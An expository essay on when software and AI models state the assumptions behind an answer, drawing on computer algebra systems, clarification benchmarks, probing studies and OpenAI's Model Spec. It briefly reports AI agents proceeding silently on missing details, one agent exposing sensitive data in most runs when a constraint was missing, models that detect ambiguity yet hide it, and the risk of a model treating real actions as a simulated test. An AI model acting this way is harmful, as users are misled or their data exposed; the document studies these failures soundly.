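Wolfram provides similar lines for language models that use the service. For "properties of diamond", the output includes the assumption that "diamond" means a mineral, along with the code for treating it as a material. *InputAssumptions* (2010) explains how a program can list the possible readings and select one, which has the same effect as clicking the buttons on the website. But a command described in *FreeformEvaluate* always uses the default reading when there are several, so its users need to know in advance that a choice exists.

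An interpretation line can also state the wrong condition. For "10 densest elemental metals", Wolfram's interpretation line states that the ranking is "by mass density", which few people would have doubted. The top result is hassium, at 41 g/cm³, but this figure is a theoretical estimate because hassium has only existed as a few short-lived atoms. The densest metal someone could actually hold is osmium, at about 22.6 g/cm³. Stating that the list includes elements nobody can obtain in bulk would have been more useful.

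### Conditions and disclaimers

A specific condition is much more useful than a general warning. In a newsgroup thread, Koch-Beuttenmueller (2000) quotes Richard Fateman's comparison. A physics student gives the power formula as the integral of x^n, and a mathematician objects that it's "not right if n=-1". In Fateman's paraphrase, Mathematica gives the answer without a guarantee and leaves the user to check it.

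The student can learn from the mathematician's objection which value to check, but the lack of a guarantee applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help anyone decide which ones to check. In a 2005 post on the blog Mathematics and Computation, the mathematician Andrej Bauer complained that Mathematica's makers don't clearly state the conditions under which its answers are correct. He had no solution, and called designing an algebra system that is both safe and useful "a big open problem".

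One way to tell a disclaimer from a condition is to check whether it would fit under many other answers. "This is for general information only" is a disclaimer because it could appear under a recipe, a tax calculation or a translation. A condition such as "This is the rate for a single person with no children" fits very few answers, and the user can tell at once whether it applies.

The user also has to understand the condition. A note that s is positive would puzzle someone who never typed the s of a Laplace transform as much as a question about its sign would. A home cook who asks why their bread didn't rise can check "if your yeast is past its date" but not "if your yeast has low fermentative activity".

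### An everyday answer

Suppose someone asks how much paint they need for a room that measures 4 metres by 5. The four walls are 18 metres long in total. If they are 2.4 metres high, their area is 43.2 square metres, and two coats have to cover 86.4 square metres. At 12 square metres per litre, that takes 7.2 litres, or slightly less after subtracting the door and windows. An assistant could answer in any of these ways:

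- "You need about 7 litres."
- "You need about 7 litres. This is only an estimate, and actual requirements may vary."
- "Assuming 2.4-metre walls, two coats, 12 square metres per litre, one door, one window, smooth plaster, no dark colour underneath and no ceiling, you need about 7 litres."
- "About 7 litres for two coats on the walls, if they're 2.4 metres high. Add 3 litres if you're painting the ceiling too."

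Someone who also wants to paint the ceiling will be about 3 litres short if they rely on the bare figure. Adding that requirements may vary doesn't help, since it gives them no reason to think of the ceiling. The long list mentions the ceiling, but only as the last of eight assumptions, and doesn't show which ones make much difference.

The version with the extra 3 litres is the best because it names the assumptions that are most likely to be wrong and that noticeably change how much paint to buy. With walls 3 metres high, for example, the job would take 9 litres. "For two coats on the walls" hardly reads as a caveat because it describes what the 7 litres will do. The condition is part of the answer, just as the denominator in 1/x shows that x cannot be zero.

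The conditions are also next to the number they affect. Stoutemyer wants an algebra system to include a condition whenever the user copies a result, and a condition in the same sentence as the figure is most likely to be copied with it. A condition at the end of a long answer, after advice on brushes and drying times, would be easier to miss.

The reply also gives the new amount if the user is painting the ceiling. An assistant can't always give the other answer in a few words. A child's dose of paracetamol depends on age or weight, so after giving the adult dose an assistant might add "Children need much less, and I'd need the child's age and weight to give a dose." For the spring, it could write "This fails at ω = k, where the swings keep growing." Both are better than "assuming a healthy adult" or "for ω ≠ k", which leave the user to work out what happens when the condition doesn't hold.

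The reply leaves out routine conditions. Paint tins usually state the coverage, and an ordinary door reduces the total by only about a quarter of a litre. Stoutemyer would replace the routine or complicated parts of a condition with an ellipsis that users can click on. GUARDIAN can similarly show all the cases, the generic answer with its condition, or the generic answer alone. Its developers, Dolzmann and Sturm, explain that it keeps computing with the full list of cases in every mode.

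A chat assistant can offer to show its working, or wait for the user to ask how it got 7 litres. This is close to what Corless and Jeffrey proposed in 1992. It is a reasonable way to handle minor conditions once the important ones are in the answer. Unlike GUARDIAN, though, an assistant may have no record of an assumption it didn't write down.

### How much clutter conditions add

Conditions take up far less space than long lists of cases, though people who object to the lists can object to conditions too. Each new question multiplies the number of cases but adds only one condition. The paracetamol answer that had to cover 16 cases needs at most three conditions if it gives only the most likely case.

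The difference is much greater for systems of linear equations. An older method for listing every case uses the determinants of square blocks within the matrix. Corless and colleagues point out that an n-by-n matrix has (2n)!/(n!)² of these, counting the empty block. That is 70 for four equations in four unknowns and 184,756 for ten. Many of the resulting cases merge or are impossible, and their own method needs far fewer cases with at most three parameters. But the generic answer needs only one condition, that the determinant of the whole matrix isn't zero.

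Conditions still accumulate. A calculation with ten steps and two new conditions at each step could end with twenty, and Stoutemyer concedes that such results "can become distractingly cluttered". He would leave out any condition that another implies, such as "x is a real number" when x ≥ 0 is already stated. He would also let users hide the conditions, as long as the system keeps them internally.

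In conversation, the main drawback of attaching conditions is the time they take to read. The good answer about paint has 23 words and the bare one has five, so the conditions add about five seconds. A half-hour trip back to the shop for more paint would take about 360 times as long, so the conditions save time overall if they prevent more than one such trip in 360 answers. This assumes that people read the conditions, which becomes less likely if every answer has several.

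Stating a condition is least useful when the user can no longer act on it. If an assistant lists flights to Portland and says it assumed Portland, Oregon, someone who meant Maine loses a few seconds. The same note comes too late if the assistant has already bought a non-refundable ticket.

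## Can the assistant tell that a condition is missing?

An assistant can't ask about a condition or attach it to an answer unless it notices that the condition matters. An algebra program can do part of this by recording the condition behind each step, such as b ≠ 0 for division by b or x > 0 for the real logarithm of x. The resulting list shows where its answer might fail.

### A linear system with a hidden exception

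Ballarin and Kauers, in *Solving Parametric Linear Systems*, use a textbook example with three unknowns, here called a, b and c, and a parameter x:

- a − 2b + 3c = 1
- 2a + xb + 6c = 6
- −a + 3b + (x − 3)c = 0

The usual method eliminates one unknown at a time. At each stage the program divides by a coefficient, called the pivot, and it can record that the pivot must not be zero:

1. Subtract twice the first equation from the second, and add the first to the third. This leaves (x + 4)b = 4 and b + xc = 1.
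2. Divide by x + 4 to get b = 4/(x + 4). Record x + 4 ≠ 0.
3. Substitute this into the other equation to get xc = x/(x + 4).
4. Divide by x to get c = 1/(x + 4). Record x ≠ 0.
5. The first equation then gives a = (x + 9)/(x + 4).

The problem at x = −4 is easy to see from the denominators. At that value, the equation (x + 4)b = 4 becomes 0 = 4, so the system has no solution.

The answer doesn't show the exception at x = 0 because x cancelled in step 4. If x is 0, both equations from step 1 reduce to b = 1, so c can be any number and a is 3 − 3c. The general formula gives a = 9/4, b = 1 and c = 1/4, which is only one of infinitely many solutions. Substituting x = 0 causes no error, so only the record from step 4 shows that a condition is missing.

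The algebra system REDUCE keeps a record like this. In an example from its manual page *SOLVE Operator*, the user solves x = az + 1 and 0 = bz − y for z and x. REDUCE returns z = y/b and x = (ay + b)/b, and stores b in a variable called `assumptions` to show that the solution holds only if b isn't zero.

A second variable, `requirements`, covers systems that usually have no solution. If the user asks for a z that satisfies both x = 2z and z = 2y, the program returns an empty list, but `requirements` contains x − 4y, which must be zero for a solution to exist. Mathematica's Solve also returns an empty list for systems like this, but it doesn't report the condition.

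According to the manual, the algorithms produce this information as a side effect of looking for a solution, so it takes little extra work. But `requirements` lists only one contradiction at a time for nonlinear equations, and users have to know that the two variables exist.

### Why the record is not enough

A pivot record can produce unnecessary warnings. Ballarin and Kauers give the matrix with rows (x, 2 − x) and (−1 − x, −1 + x). Every entry contains x, so whichever pivot the program chooses, it has to record a condition such as x ≠ 0. But the determinant is x(x − 1) + (2 − x)(1 + x), which equals 2 for every x, so the matrix is never singular and a warning about x = 0 would be pointless. Adding the first row to the second gives (−1, 1), which provides a pivot that needs no condition, but the program has to find that step.

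To be complete, a program must also follow up each recorded condition. When a pivot might be zero, Ballarin and Kauers' program solves both the zero and nonzero cases. It chooses pivots without parameters where possible, so it has to split less often. They tested it on 540 random matrices, from 4 × 4 to 6 × 6, with a limit of 450 seconds each on a computer of the time. It solved 145 without any shortcuts and 224 with all of them.

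The difficulty is the number of cases. For an n-by-n system, Corless and colleagues describe a worst case with up to n choices at each of n levels. *A Logic Based Approach to Finding Real Singularities* (2020) says that after more than 30 years of research this kind of elimination was "still not widely available" in computer algebra systems, and suggests the number of cases as one reason.

A record also covers only the steps the program carries out itself. If the program takes an integral from a stored table, the record won't include the division that caused the exception, because whoever wrote the table had already done it.

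People also miss cases. Jeffrey and colleagues, who warned that "the automatic discovery of exceptional cases is not easy", published in 2018 what they called a list of every special case for the integral of (α^(σz) − α^(λz))². None of its six lines gives α = 1 as a special case, although they note above the list that the formula fails at that value. It therefore falls under "otherwise", where the formula divides by ln 1, which is zero.

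A language model doesn't have even this imperfect record. When it answers the paracetamol question with the adult dose, it performs no step, like dividing by a variable that could be zero, that would reveal its assumption that the patient is an adult, and its written reasoning may never mention age.

### Research agents with incomplete questions

A deep research agent searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with sources. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, an October 2026 study, introduced UNDERSPEC-DR, a test of whether such agents notice that a question is incomplete.

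The study began with what people actually leave out. Three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, used an agent called DR Tulu for two weeks. Whenever an answer disappointed them, they rewrote the question and tried again until they were satisfied. This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 pairs, the final question contained information that the first one lacked:

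| Missing information | Share of the 176 pairs |
|---|---|
| Scope, such as the period, place or population | 45% |
| Terminology, such as the exact name of a substance | 37% |
| Preferences, such as the comparison or format wanted | 33% |

About a fifth of the pairs lacked more than one kind. The sample includes only questions that failed at the first attempt, so it can't show how often researchers leave out something important.

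Next, GPT-5.4 mini removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks: ResearchQA, ScholarQA-Bench and DeepResearch Bench. Some versions lacked one kind and others lacked every kind the original contained. Two members of the team checked the rewritten questions and corrected some. In a separate test on the three researchers' own questions, GPT-4o tried to tell the rewritten versions from the ones people had written. It was right 58% and 54% of the time in two attempts, which is close to chance.

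Three agents answered both the complete and the incomplete questions: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. Their instructions did not mention that a question might be incomplete. The table shows the results for questions with every kind of information removed.

| Benchmark and agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing | Fall in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
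| ResearchQA, DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 62.8% |
| ResearchQA, GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 64.8% |
| ResearchQA, Tongyi | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 60.2% |
| ScholarQA-Bench, DR Tulu | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% | 35.5% |
| ScholarQA-Bench, GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% | 25.8% |
| ScholarQA-Bench, Tongyi | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% | 52.8% |
| DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% | 43.6% |
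| DeepResearch Bench, GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% | 45.4% |
| DeepResearch Bench, Tongyi | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% | 40.0% |

GPT-5.4 mini sorted the answers into the three kinds of behaviour, using the agents' reasoning as well as their final text. Its labels closely matched the human labels on a sample of 192. An agent could still have detected a missing condition without mentioning it in either place.

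The agents were worse at noticing a gap when only the scope was missing, which is the case closest to an unstated condition. None asked for clarification in more than 1.7% of those cases on any benchmark, and on ResearchQA between 93% and 97% of answers gave no sign that the agent had noticed. Average quality on ResearchQA fell from 0.791 to 0.615 for DR Tulu, from 0.610 to 0.466 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.840 to 0.681 for Tongyi. Vaguer terminology lowered the ResearchQA scores further. Missing preferences usually lowered scores less, and many of those differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

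Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every answer against the complete question, which the agent hadn't seen, so an agent could score low even if it answered the question it was given well. One complete question was about nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people who cough up blood. That may have been a good answer to the incomplete question, but its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

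Citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany, showed no statistically significant change when the questions lost all their details. It went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. (Tongyi doesn't cite its sources, and only two of the benchmarks allowed this measurement.) A reader who checks the sources could therefore confirm that they support the report and still not learn that it covers the wrong patients.

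The study did find something that slightly resembles a pivot record. For each word in an agent's searches, it checked whether the word came from the user's question, an earlier search or a document the agent had already found. When information was missing, the share of words from none of these sources rose in most cases, and most consistently when the scope was missing. If a user asks about a drug and the agent searches for "adults", the new word may be a silent assumption. But new words may also be harmless synonyms or good ideas, and nobody has yet tested how well they reveal a missing condition.

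### Stated assumptions and lower scores

In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers that gave no sign the assistant had noticed the gap, which seems to count against attaching conditions.

The most likely explanation, which the study also suggests, is that agents state assumptions on harder questions. One question asked how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema. With "moderate-to-severe" removed, there was little sign that anything was missing, and DR Tulu still got full marks. Another question asked about the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* builds to trap worms. When the rewritten version said only "a fungus", DR Tulu said it would interpret the question as being about two kinds of fungi, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. The score fell because the name was missing,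 and DR Tulu wouldn't have done better by leaving its interpretation unstated.

This effect can be large. Suppose 80 questions have minor gaps that reduce quality by 10%, and 20 have serious gaps that reduce it by 50%. If an agent states assumptions only for the serious ones, its flagged answers lose five times as much quality as the others, even if flagging has no effect. The study's comparison also pools different agents and benchmarks, and stated assumptions were much more common on DeepResearch Bench than elsewhere, so the flagged and unflagged answers cover different questions.

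A fair test would give the same questions to the same agent twice, once with an instruction to state its assumptions and once without. It would also have to credit the corrections that stated assumptions make possible. A person who reads "I have assumed you mean adults" can correct the agent straight away, but the scores in this study measure only how well the first answer covers the original question.

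### Recognising ambiguity without mentioning it

An assistant might also notice a gap and say nothing. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested this by asking ten models to answer 1,000 factual questions and, in a separate test, to judge whether each question was ambiguous. Human annotators had already labelled 575 of the questions ambiguous, including "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version.

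These are some of the results when the models had no supporting documents:

| Model | Called an ambiguous question ambiguous | Called a clear question ambiguous | Asked about an ambiguous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |

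Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but don't reveal it unless someone asks. The gap between the first and last columns is large, but the middle column suggests that the models don't recognise ambiguity well. GPT-4.1 also called about half of the clear questions ambiguous. Averaging each model's accuracy on the two kinds of question gives between 51% and 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so unnecessarily for about half of the clear questions.

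The test also didn't count stated assumptions separately. A reply such as "In the 1982 film, Annie was played by Aileen Quinn" would count as a plain answer, even though it tells the user which version the model chose. The models tested are old, and newer ones may judge ambiguity much better.

A more recent experiment gives a clearer example of a model noticing that information is missing and carrying on anyway. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) hid the text of the task from agents in a simulated online shop. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions, not counting any questions it asked. In 920 of them it wrote that the requirements were missing or unclear, but a second model judged that all 920 actions depended on the missing details.

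Liu and colleagues describe agents that don't mention the problem. One model, told to "finalize" something, chose the safer reading and saved it instead of sending it, but didn't tell the user there was a choice. In another case, the instruction broke off where a detail should have been, which left the sentence ungrammatical, and the agent carried on anyway.

### A signal before the first word

A model's written output may not reflect all the information in its internal calculations, so some researchers examine those calculations directly. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, did this with questions that have no answer, such as 84 ÷ 0, the inverse of a singular matrix, or the value of a line of code that can only produce an error. They paired each question with a similar one that has an answer. A computer algebra system would normally report an error on the unanswerable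 questions, but language models sometimes return a number. For example, one model gave 0 for cot(−540°), which is undefined.

Before a model produces its first word, it has turned the question into a long list of numbers. Du and Hu looked for a single direction in these numbers that separates impossible questions from answerable ones:

1. They identified the main ways in which answerable questions vary among themselves, such as topic and wording, and removed that variation.
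2. They took the average of what remained for impossible questions and subtracted the average for answerable ones.
3. They scored new questions by how closely their numbers pointed in the resulting direction.

Across 11 open models and two sets of questions, one on mathematics and one on code, the average AUC for separating impossible questions from answerable ones was 0.939. This means that a randomly chosen impossible question will score higher than a randomly chosen answerable one about 94% of the time. A signal that something is wrong is therefore usually present before the model starts to answer.

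Du and Hu then compared this direction with the one associated with refusing harmful requests. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.087, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. The mechanism behind these refusals therefore seems to make almost no use of the signal that a calculation is impossible. The signal was more closely related to whether a model's answer acknowledged the fault, with an average cosine of 0.40 in the main comparison.

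Adding the signal during generation also made models more likely to treat a good question as invalid, and subtracting it made them more likely to answer an impossible one. In ten of 24 tests on four models, the effect was at least 30 percentage points larger than that of a random change. In another ten it was positive but smaller, and the other four had too few cases to measure it properly.

The same signal was present in six base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, with an average AUC of about 0.98 on mathematics. Du and Hu therefore argue that the models recognize when a condition is missing, but that this recognition doesn't reliably lead them to decline to answer. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) found a comparable signal for ambiguous questions in a handful of neurons in three small open models.

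We can't conclude that a model registers every unstated condition. The paracetamol question is valid but has several answers, unlike "84 ÷ 0", which is itself faulty. Du and Hu came closest to testing for missing information with questions whose answers weren't in the accompanying passage. Adding the signal made models treat answerable questions as unanswerable only 4 to 24 points more often than a random change did. Du and Hu treat these passage-based questions as a limit of their findings.

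### Knowing that something is missing and knowing what

Huang and colleagues' *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* tests the harder skill of working out which information is missing. It uses 5,251 problems from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In most of them, the researchers removed the facts themselves, so they know exactly how many missing facts are needed to settle the answer.

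In one test, models read logic problems that each lacked at least one fact and chose how many were missing, from none to four. They answered "none" only 0.6% of the time, but this isn't strong evidence of good detection, since a model that always reported a gap would never have made this mistake. When two or more facts were missing, the models chose the right number less than half the time. With exactly two missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

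The models then had to name the missing facts. When two were missing, no model picked exactly the right set in more than 40% of problems, and when three were missing, none did so in more than 20%. Telling them how many to look for helped only a little. They solved the logic problems correctly when given all the missing values, so their difficulty was finding the right facts rather than reasoning from them.

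When the models could ask for one fact at a time, they often stopped asking too early. With the paracetamol question, a model might ask for the patient's age and then give a dose without asking about liver disease. In the logic problems, models that asked for an irrelevant fact first and a relevant one second usually did nearly as well as those that began with a relevant one.

Huang and colleagues also read the models' first steps of reasoning. Models that mentioned the relevant facts in those steps were more likely to end up with enough information, but merely recognising that the problem was incomplete made almost no difference.

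### Knowledge or training

Su and Cardie argue that models learn to leave their uncertainty unstated because people who rate answers tend to reward direct replies. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits Du and Hu's finding that the signal exists before assistant training and that this training makes little use of it. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model to ask better questions, which suggests that developers can change this behavior.

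Training a model to flag a missing condition helps only if it can identify the right one. Huang and colleagues' models had good reason to think that something was missing and still chose the wrong facts. Rewarding such a model for asking more questions could produce more irrelevant ones, unless the reward depends on what the questions uncover.

The kind of gap matters as well. *AM-Bench* (2026) removed or blurred different parts of the instructions that agents received. The table shows how often the agents in the test met its standard for compliance:

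| What was wrong with the instructions | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Goal or background missing or vague | above 90% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 46.6% |
| Constraint missing | 4.7% |

The difference between the last two rows fits the idea that ambiguity is easier to notice than missing information. AgentAbstain's results suggest the opposite, so the question is still open. An agent also can't be expected to follow a rule it has never seen.

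The results for one agent, Codex running on the model GLM-5.3, help explain the scores. When the goal was missing, the agent failed to take a final action in 71.7% of runs. When a constraint was missing, it failed to take one in only 2.9% of runs, but it exposed sensitive data in 95%. A missing goal usually got in the way of the work, whereas a missing constraint is more like the cancelled x in the linear system, because the agent can finish without it and the result looks complete.

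## Which missing conditions are worth mentioning?

An assistant that notices several missing conditions must decide which to mention. Mathematica's Solve function selects by type, dropping solutions that require an exact equation between parameters but keeping those that require inequalities.

### How Solve makes the cut

Users can move the cut by allowing a certain number of equations between parameters. Wolfram Research's *MaxExtraConditions* (2010), the reference page for this option, gives an example:

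ax⁵ + bx² + cx + d = 0

For most values of a, this has five solutions. If a is zero, it becomes a quadratic equation with two solutions, and if b is zero as well, it has only one. Each step down requires one more equation between the parameters:

| Equations allowed | Solutions that this setting adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | the five solutions of the full equation |
| 1 | the two solutions of bx² + cx + d = 0, if a = 0 |
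| 2 | x = −d/c, if a = 0 and b = 0 |

If all four parameters are zero, every x is a solution, but Solve leaves this out unless the user allows at least four equations.

The "Automatic" setting allows only as many equations as the problem needs to have any solution at all. Wolfram's example has three equations:

- (x − a)(x − b) = 0
- (x − c)(x − d) = 0
- (x − a)(x − e) = 0

If the five parameters are all different, no x satisfies all three equations, so the default answer is an empty list. But x = a satisfies two of them, and it satisfies the third if a equals c or d. That is one extra equality between parameters, whereas x = b needs two, because b has to equal e and also c or d. "Automatic" therefore returns x = a with its condition and leaves out x = b. This seems better than an empty list, since the user learns that a solution can exist.

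The setting "Infinity" returns every solution but, unlike "All", leaves out conditions such as a ≠ 0.

The rule is convenient because a program can apply it without knowing anything about the user. It also has a geometric justification. With two parameters, the possible pairs (a, b) fill a plane, while the pairs with a = b form a line, which has no area, so a point chosen at random from the plane has zero chance of falling on that line.

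### Exceptions that people choose on purpose

People often choose parameter values because they are simple or useful, so an exception that occurs at only one value can still come up in practice. They set a coefficient to zero to remove a term, or make two masses equal because the symmetrical problem is easier. Engineers tune a radio receiver to resonance to pick out a station. If a teacher picks n at random from the whole numbers from −5 to 5 for an exercise on integrating x^n, there is a 1 in 11 chance of getting the exception, −1, even though a single point has no length on the number line.

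An exception of size zero can even be certain to occur. For example, s² + c² = 1 always holds when s and c are the sine and cosine of the same angle.

Conversely, a condition can exclude half of all numbers but affect very few users. Stoutemyer mentions e^(rt) as a model of growth at a positive interest rate r. If a result requires r ≥ 0, few people calculating growth in a savings account need a note saying so, because their interest rates are rarely negative.

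The chance of an exception depends on who is asking. Only a small share of people are pregnant at any given time, but they probably make up a much larger share of those who ask whether it's safe to eat Brie. The wording matters too. "How much paracetamol can I give?" suggests that the patient is someone else, quite possibly a child, while "How much can I take?" makes an adult more likely.

### A rule based on cost

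Probability isn't enough by itself, since a rare mistake can be expensive and a common one trivial. A better rule compares the expected cost of staying silent, flagging the assumption and asking. It needs six quantities, with costs in minutes of the user's time:

- p, the chance that the assumption is wrong
- L, the loss if it is wrong and nobody notices
- q, the chance that a user acts on the flag when the assumption is wrong
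- r, the loss if the user does act on it, such as the time it takes to ask again
- f, the cost of reading the flag
- a, the cost of a question

The expected costs are then:

- silence: pL
- a flag: f + p((1 − q)L + qr)
- a question: a

Everyone who gets a flag spends effort f reading it. If the assumption is wrong, those who overlook the flag lose L and those who act on it lose only r. Answering a question takes the same effort whether or not the assumption would have been right.

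Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied this kind of reasoning to software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut read a user's email and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. It then compared the expected value of doing nothing, asking the user and going ahead. This comparison produces two thresholds of likelihood. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one. The version here assumes the assistant will answer anyway and adds the option of flagging a condition.

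Suppose that q = 0.7, r = 5, f = 0.2 (12 seconds) and a = 3. These numbers are invented, but they show how the best choice changes with p and L:

| p | L | Silence | Flag | Question | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 3 | silence |
| 0.02 | 100 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 3 | flag |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30.00 | 10.25 | 3 | question |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 200.00 | 60.27 | 3 | question |

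With L = 100, flagging is better than staying silent when pq(L − r) is greater than f, which happens once p exceeds 0.3%. Asking becomes better than flagging at about 8.4%. This range is wide, so the assistant doesn't need a precise estimate of p. If it estimates p at 2% and flags the assumption, flagging is the best choice even if the true figure is 0.5% or 7%.

With L = 10,000, flagging loses the least time only if p is between about 1 in 35,000 and 1 in 1,070. At p = 2%, asking is better only because some people overlook the flag. If everyone acted on it, flagging would lose 0.3 minutes, far less than asking. The flag would need to work at least 98.6% of the time to do as well as asking.

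A flag can also be worse than silence. At p = 0.02 and L = 100, this happens if fewer than about 11% of the people who need the flag act on it.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule considers one condition at a time, but users have limited attention for flags. At p = 0.02 and L = 100, a single flag saves an average of 1.13 minutes compared with silence. Ten such flags would save 11.3 minutes if users read each as carefully as they would read one alone. If the length of the list reduced q from 0.7 to 0.1, each flag would take slightly more time than it saved, and the user would be better off with one well-chosen flag than with all ten.

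The rule also assumes that someone is there to answer the question and answers it correctly. If 5% of replies are wrong, asking takes 13 minutes on average instead of 3 in the last row of the table, which is still much less than a flag. But if an agent starts work in the evening and gets no reply for ten hours, a rises to 600 minutes. A flag, at about 60, is then better, but only if the agent can still undo its work in the morning.

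The rule also ignores how losses are spread across people, because it adds them all together. Suppose 1,000 people ask a question with p = 0.001 and L = 100. If the assistant stays silent, one of them loses 100 minutes. If it flags the condition, everyone spends 12 seconds reading the flag, which adds up to 200 minutes, and that one person's expected loss falls to 33.5 minutes. The rule recommends silence because a total loss of 100 minutes is less than one of 233.5. Someone who thinks a large loss for one person is worse than a tiny loss for many could reasonably disagree. The case for flagging is stronger if the loss is an injury, which nobody can sensibly convert into minutes of reading.

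The rule takes the assumption as given, but an assistant can sometimes choose a safer one. If a shop closes at either 5 or 6 pm, and 6 is more likely, it may still be best to plan around 5. If the shop actually closes at 6, the customer just arrives early, whereas wrongly assuming 6 could mean a wasted trip. A cautious assumption can make p larger and the total loss smaller.

### Loud and quiet failures

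L is the loss if nobody notices the mistake, but some mistakes are hard to miss. For example, anyone who sets n = −1 in x^(n+1)/(n+1) gets a division-by-zero error, which alerts them to the problem without making everyone else read a warning.

To add this to the rule, let v be the chance that the user notices a wrong assumption in time to lose only r. The expected loss from silence is then p(vr + (1 − v)L). In the second row of the table, where a flag was the best choice, v was zero. If v is 0.99 instead, the expected loss is 0.12 minutes with silence and 0.31 minutes with a flag. With that row's other numbers unchanged, silence is better whenever v is above about 0.85.

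Stoutemyer gives an example of a quiet failure. Many programs could simplify ln(xy) − ln(x) to ln(y), as students learn to do at school. For x = y = −1, the two expressions have different values:

- ln(xy) − ln(x) = ln(1) − ln(−1) = 0 − iπ = −iπ
- ln(y) = ln(−1) = iπ

Here i is the square root of −1, and ln(−1) is iπ because e^(iπ) = −1. The wrong value, −iπ, causes no error message and passes an obvious check, because e^(−iπ) is also −1. The difference may show up only later, for example when someone takes a square root by halving the logarithm and then applying the exponential function. This gives i from iπ but −i from −iπ.

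For real numbers other than zero, the simplification fails only if x and y are both negative. Stoutemyer points out that a user could prevent the problem by declaring at least one of them positive, but would have to anticipate it. Solve's distinction between equations and inequalities would work well here, because the exception covers a quarter of the plane.

Stoutemyer's calculator shows where the original expression has a value if the result hides this. A note like that wouldn't be enough here, because with complex numbers both expressions have a value at x = y = −1, and the values differ.

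A wrong assumption about date order can cause an obvious error or a hidden one. If a program assumes that the month comes first, it will reject 25/04 because there is no 25th month, but it will read 03/04 as 4 March even if the user meant 3 April. In an ordinary year, the wrong order gives an impossible date for 221 of the 365 days, the correct date for 12, such as 5 May, and a plausible but wrong date for the other 132, or 36%. An assistant can make this mistake visible simply by writing the month as a word in its reply, as in "3 April".

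Advice from an assistant varies in the same way. If the assistant assumes the wrong version of a program, the user will often get an error message as soon as they type the command, but a tax figure based on the wrong country will look normal.

An assistant should also mention a condition if the user might notice the failure too late to fix it. Someone whose files have disappeared will notice, but may not be able to recover them. Paracetamol is a particularly bad case, because an overdose can cause serious liver damage after a first day with few or no symptoms. A parent who gives a child too much may see no sign of the mistake, in either the answer or the child, when treatment would work best.

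### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. An early 2025 version included a rule titled "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate," which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This was a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the Model Spec. A model can set a guideline aside if the context suggests that the user would prefer something else, even if the user never says so.

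In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that does damage by wrongly assuming "clean up my desktop" means deleting all the files. OpenAI said the assistant should work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and ask questions where appropriate. This test is useful because it applies to the action and not just the request. Deleting the files would be disastrous if the assistant had misread the user, but moving them all into a folder is acceptable under either reading, so an assistant that did that would hardly need to ask.

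Some of OpenAI's sample replies show how briefly an assistant can state an assumption. In an example from the October 2025 version, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address (OpenAI, 2025). The approved reply labels the details "Office of the Mayor" without asking which number the user wants. In the next example, the user says they wanted the mayor's personal number, and the assistant declines to give it. Another user asks for estate agents in a Texas city, and the approved reply lists those "who seem to have the most online presence". OpenAI wrote these examples to illustrate its privacy rules, but the assistant also tells both users in a few words how it interpreted their requests.

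OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the spec's advice on unclear requests. The model should cover every reading of an ambiguous question if possible. It should check with people who might not endorse their request on reflection or might want to take a new opportunity, and it should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. This advice combines several positions in the debate and largely leaves the model to choose between them.

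The new version also warns against treating a prediction of what someone would decide as a decision they have already made. For example, a model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't act as if the user had already changed their mind. The warning makes more sense as a distinction between facts and choices than it does taken literally, when it might seem to forbid a good deal of silent assuming. An assistant's guess about a patient's age is either right or wrong, but until a user has decided whether to apologise to a colleague, there may be no right answer to guess.

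OpenAI tells the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This makes sense even if most such tasks are tests, because a model that wrongly assumes its actions are simulated could do real damage, while the opposite mistake only makes it more careful than it needs to be.

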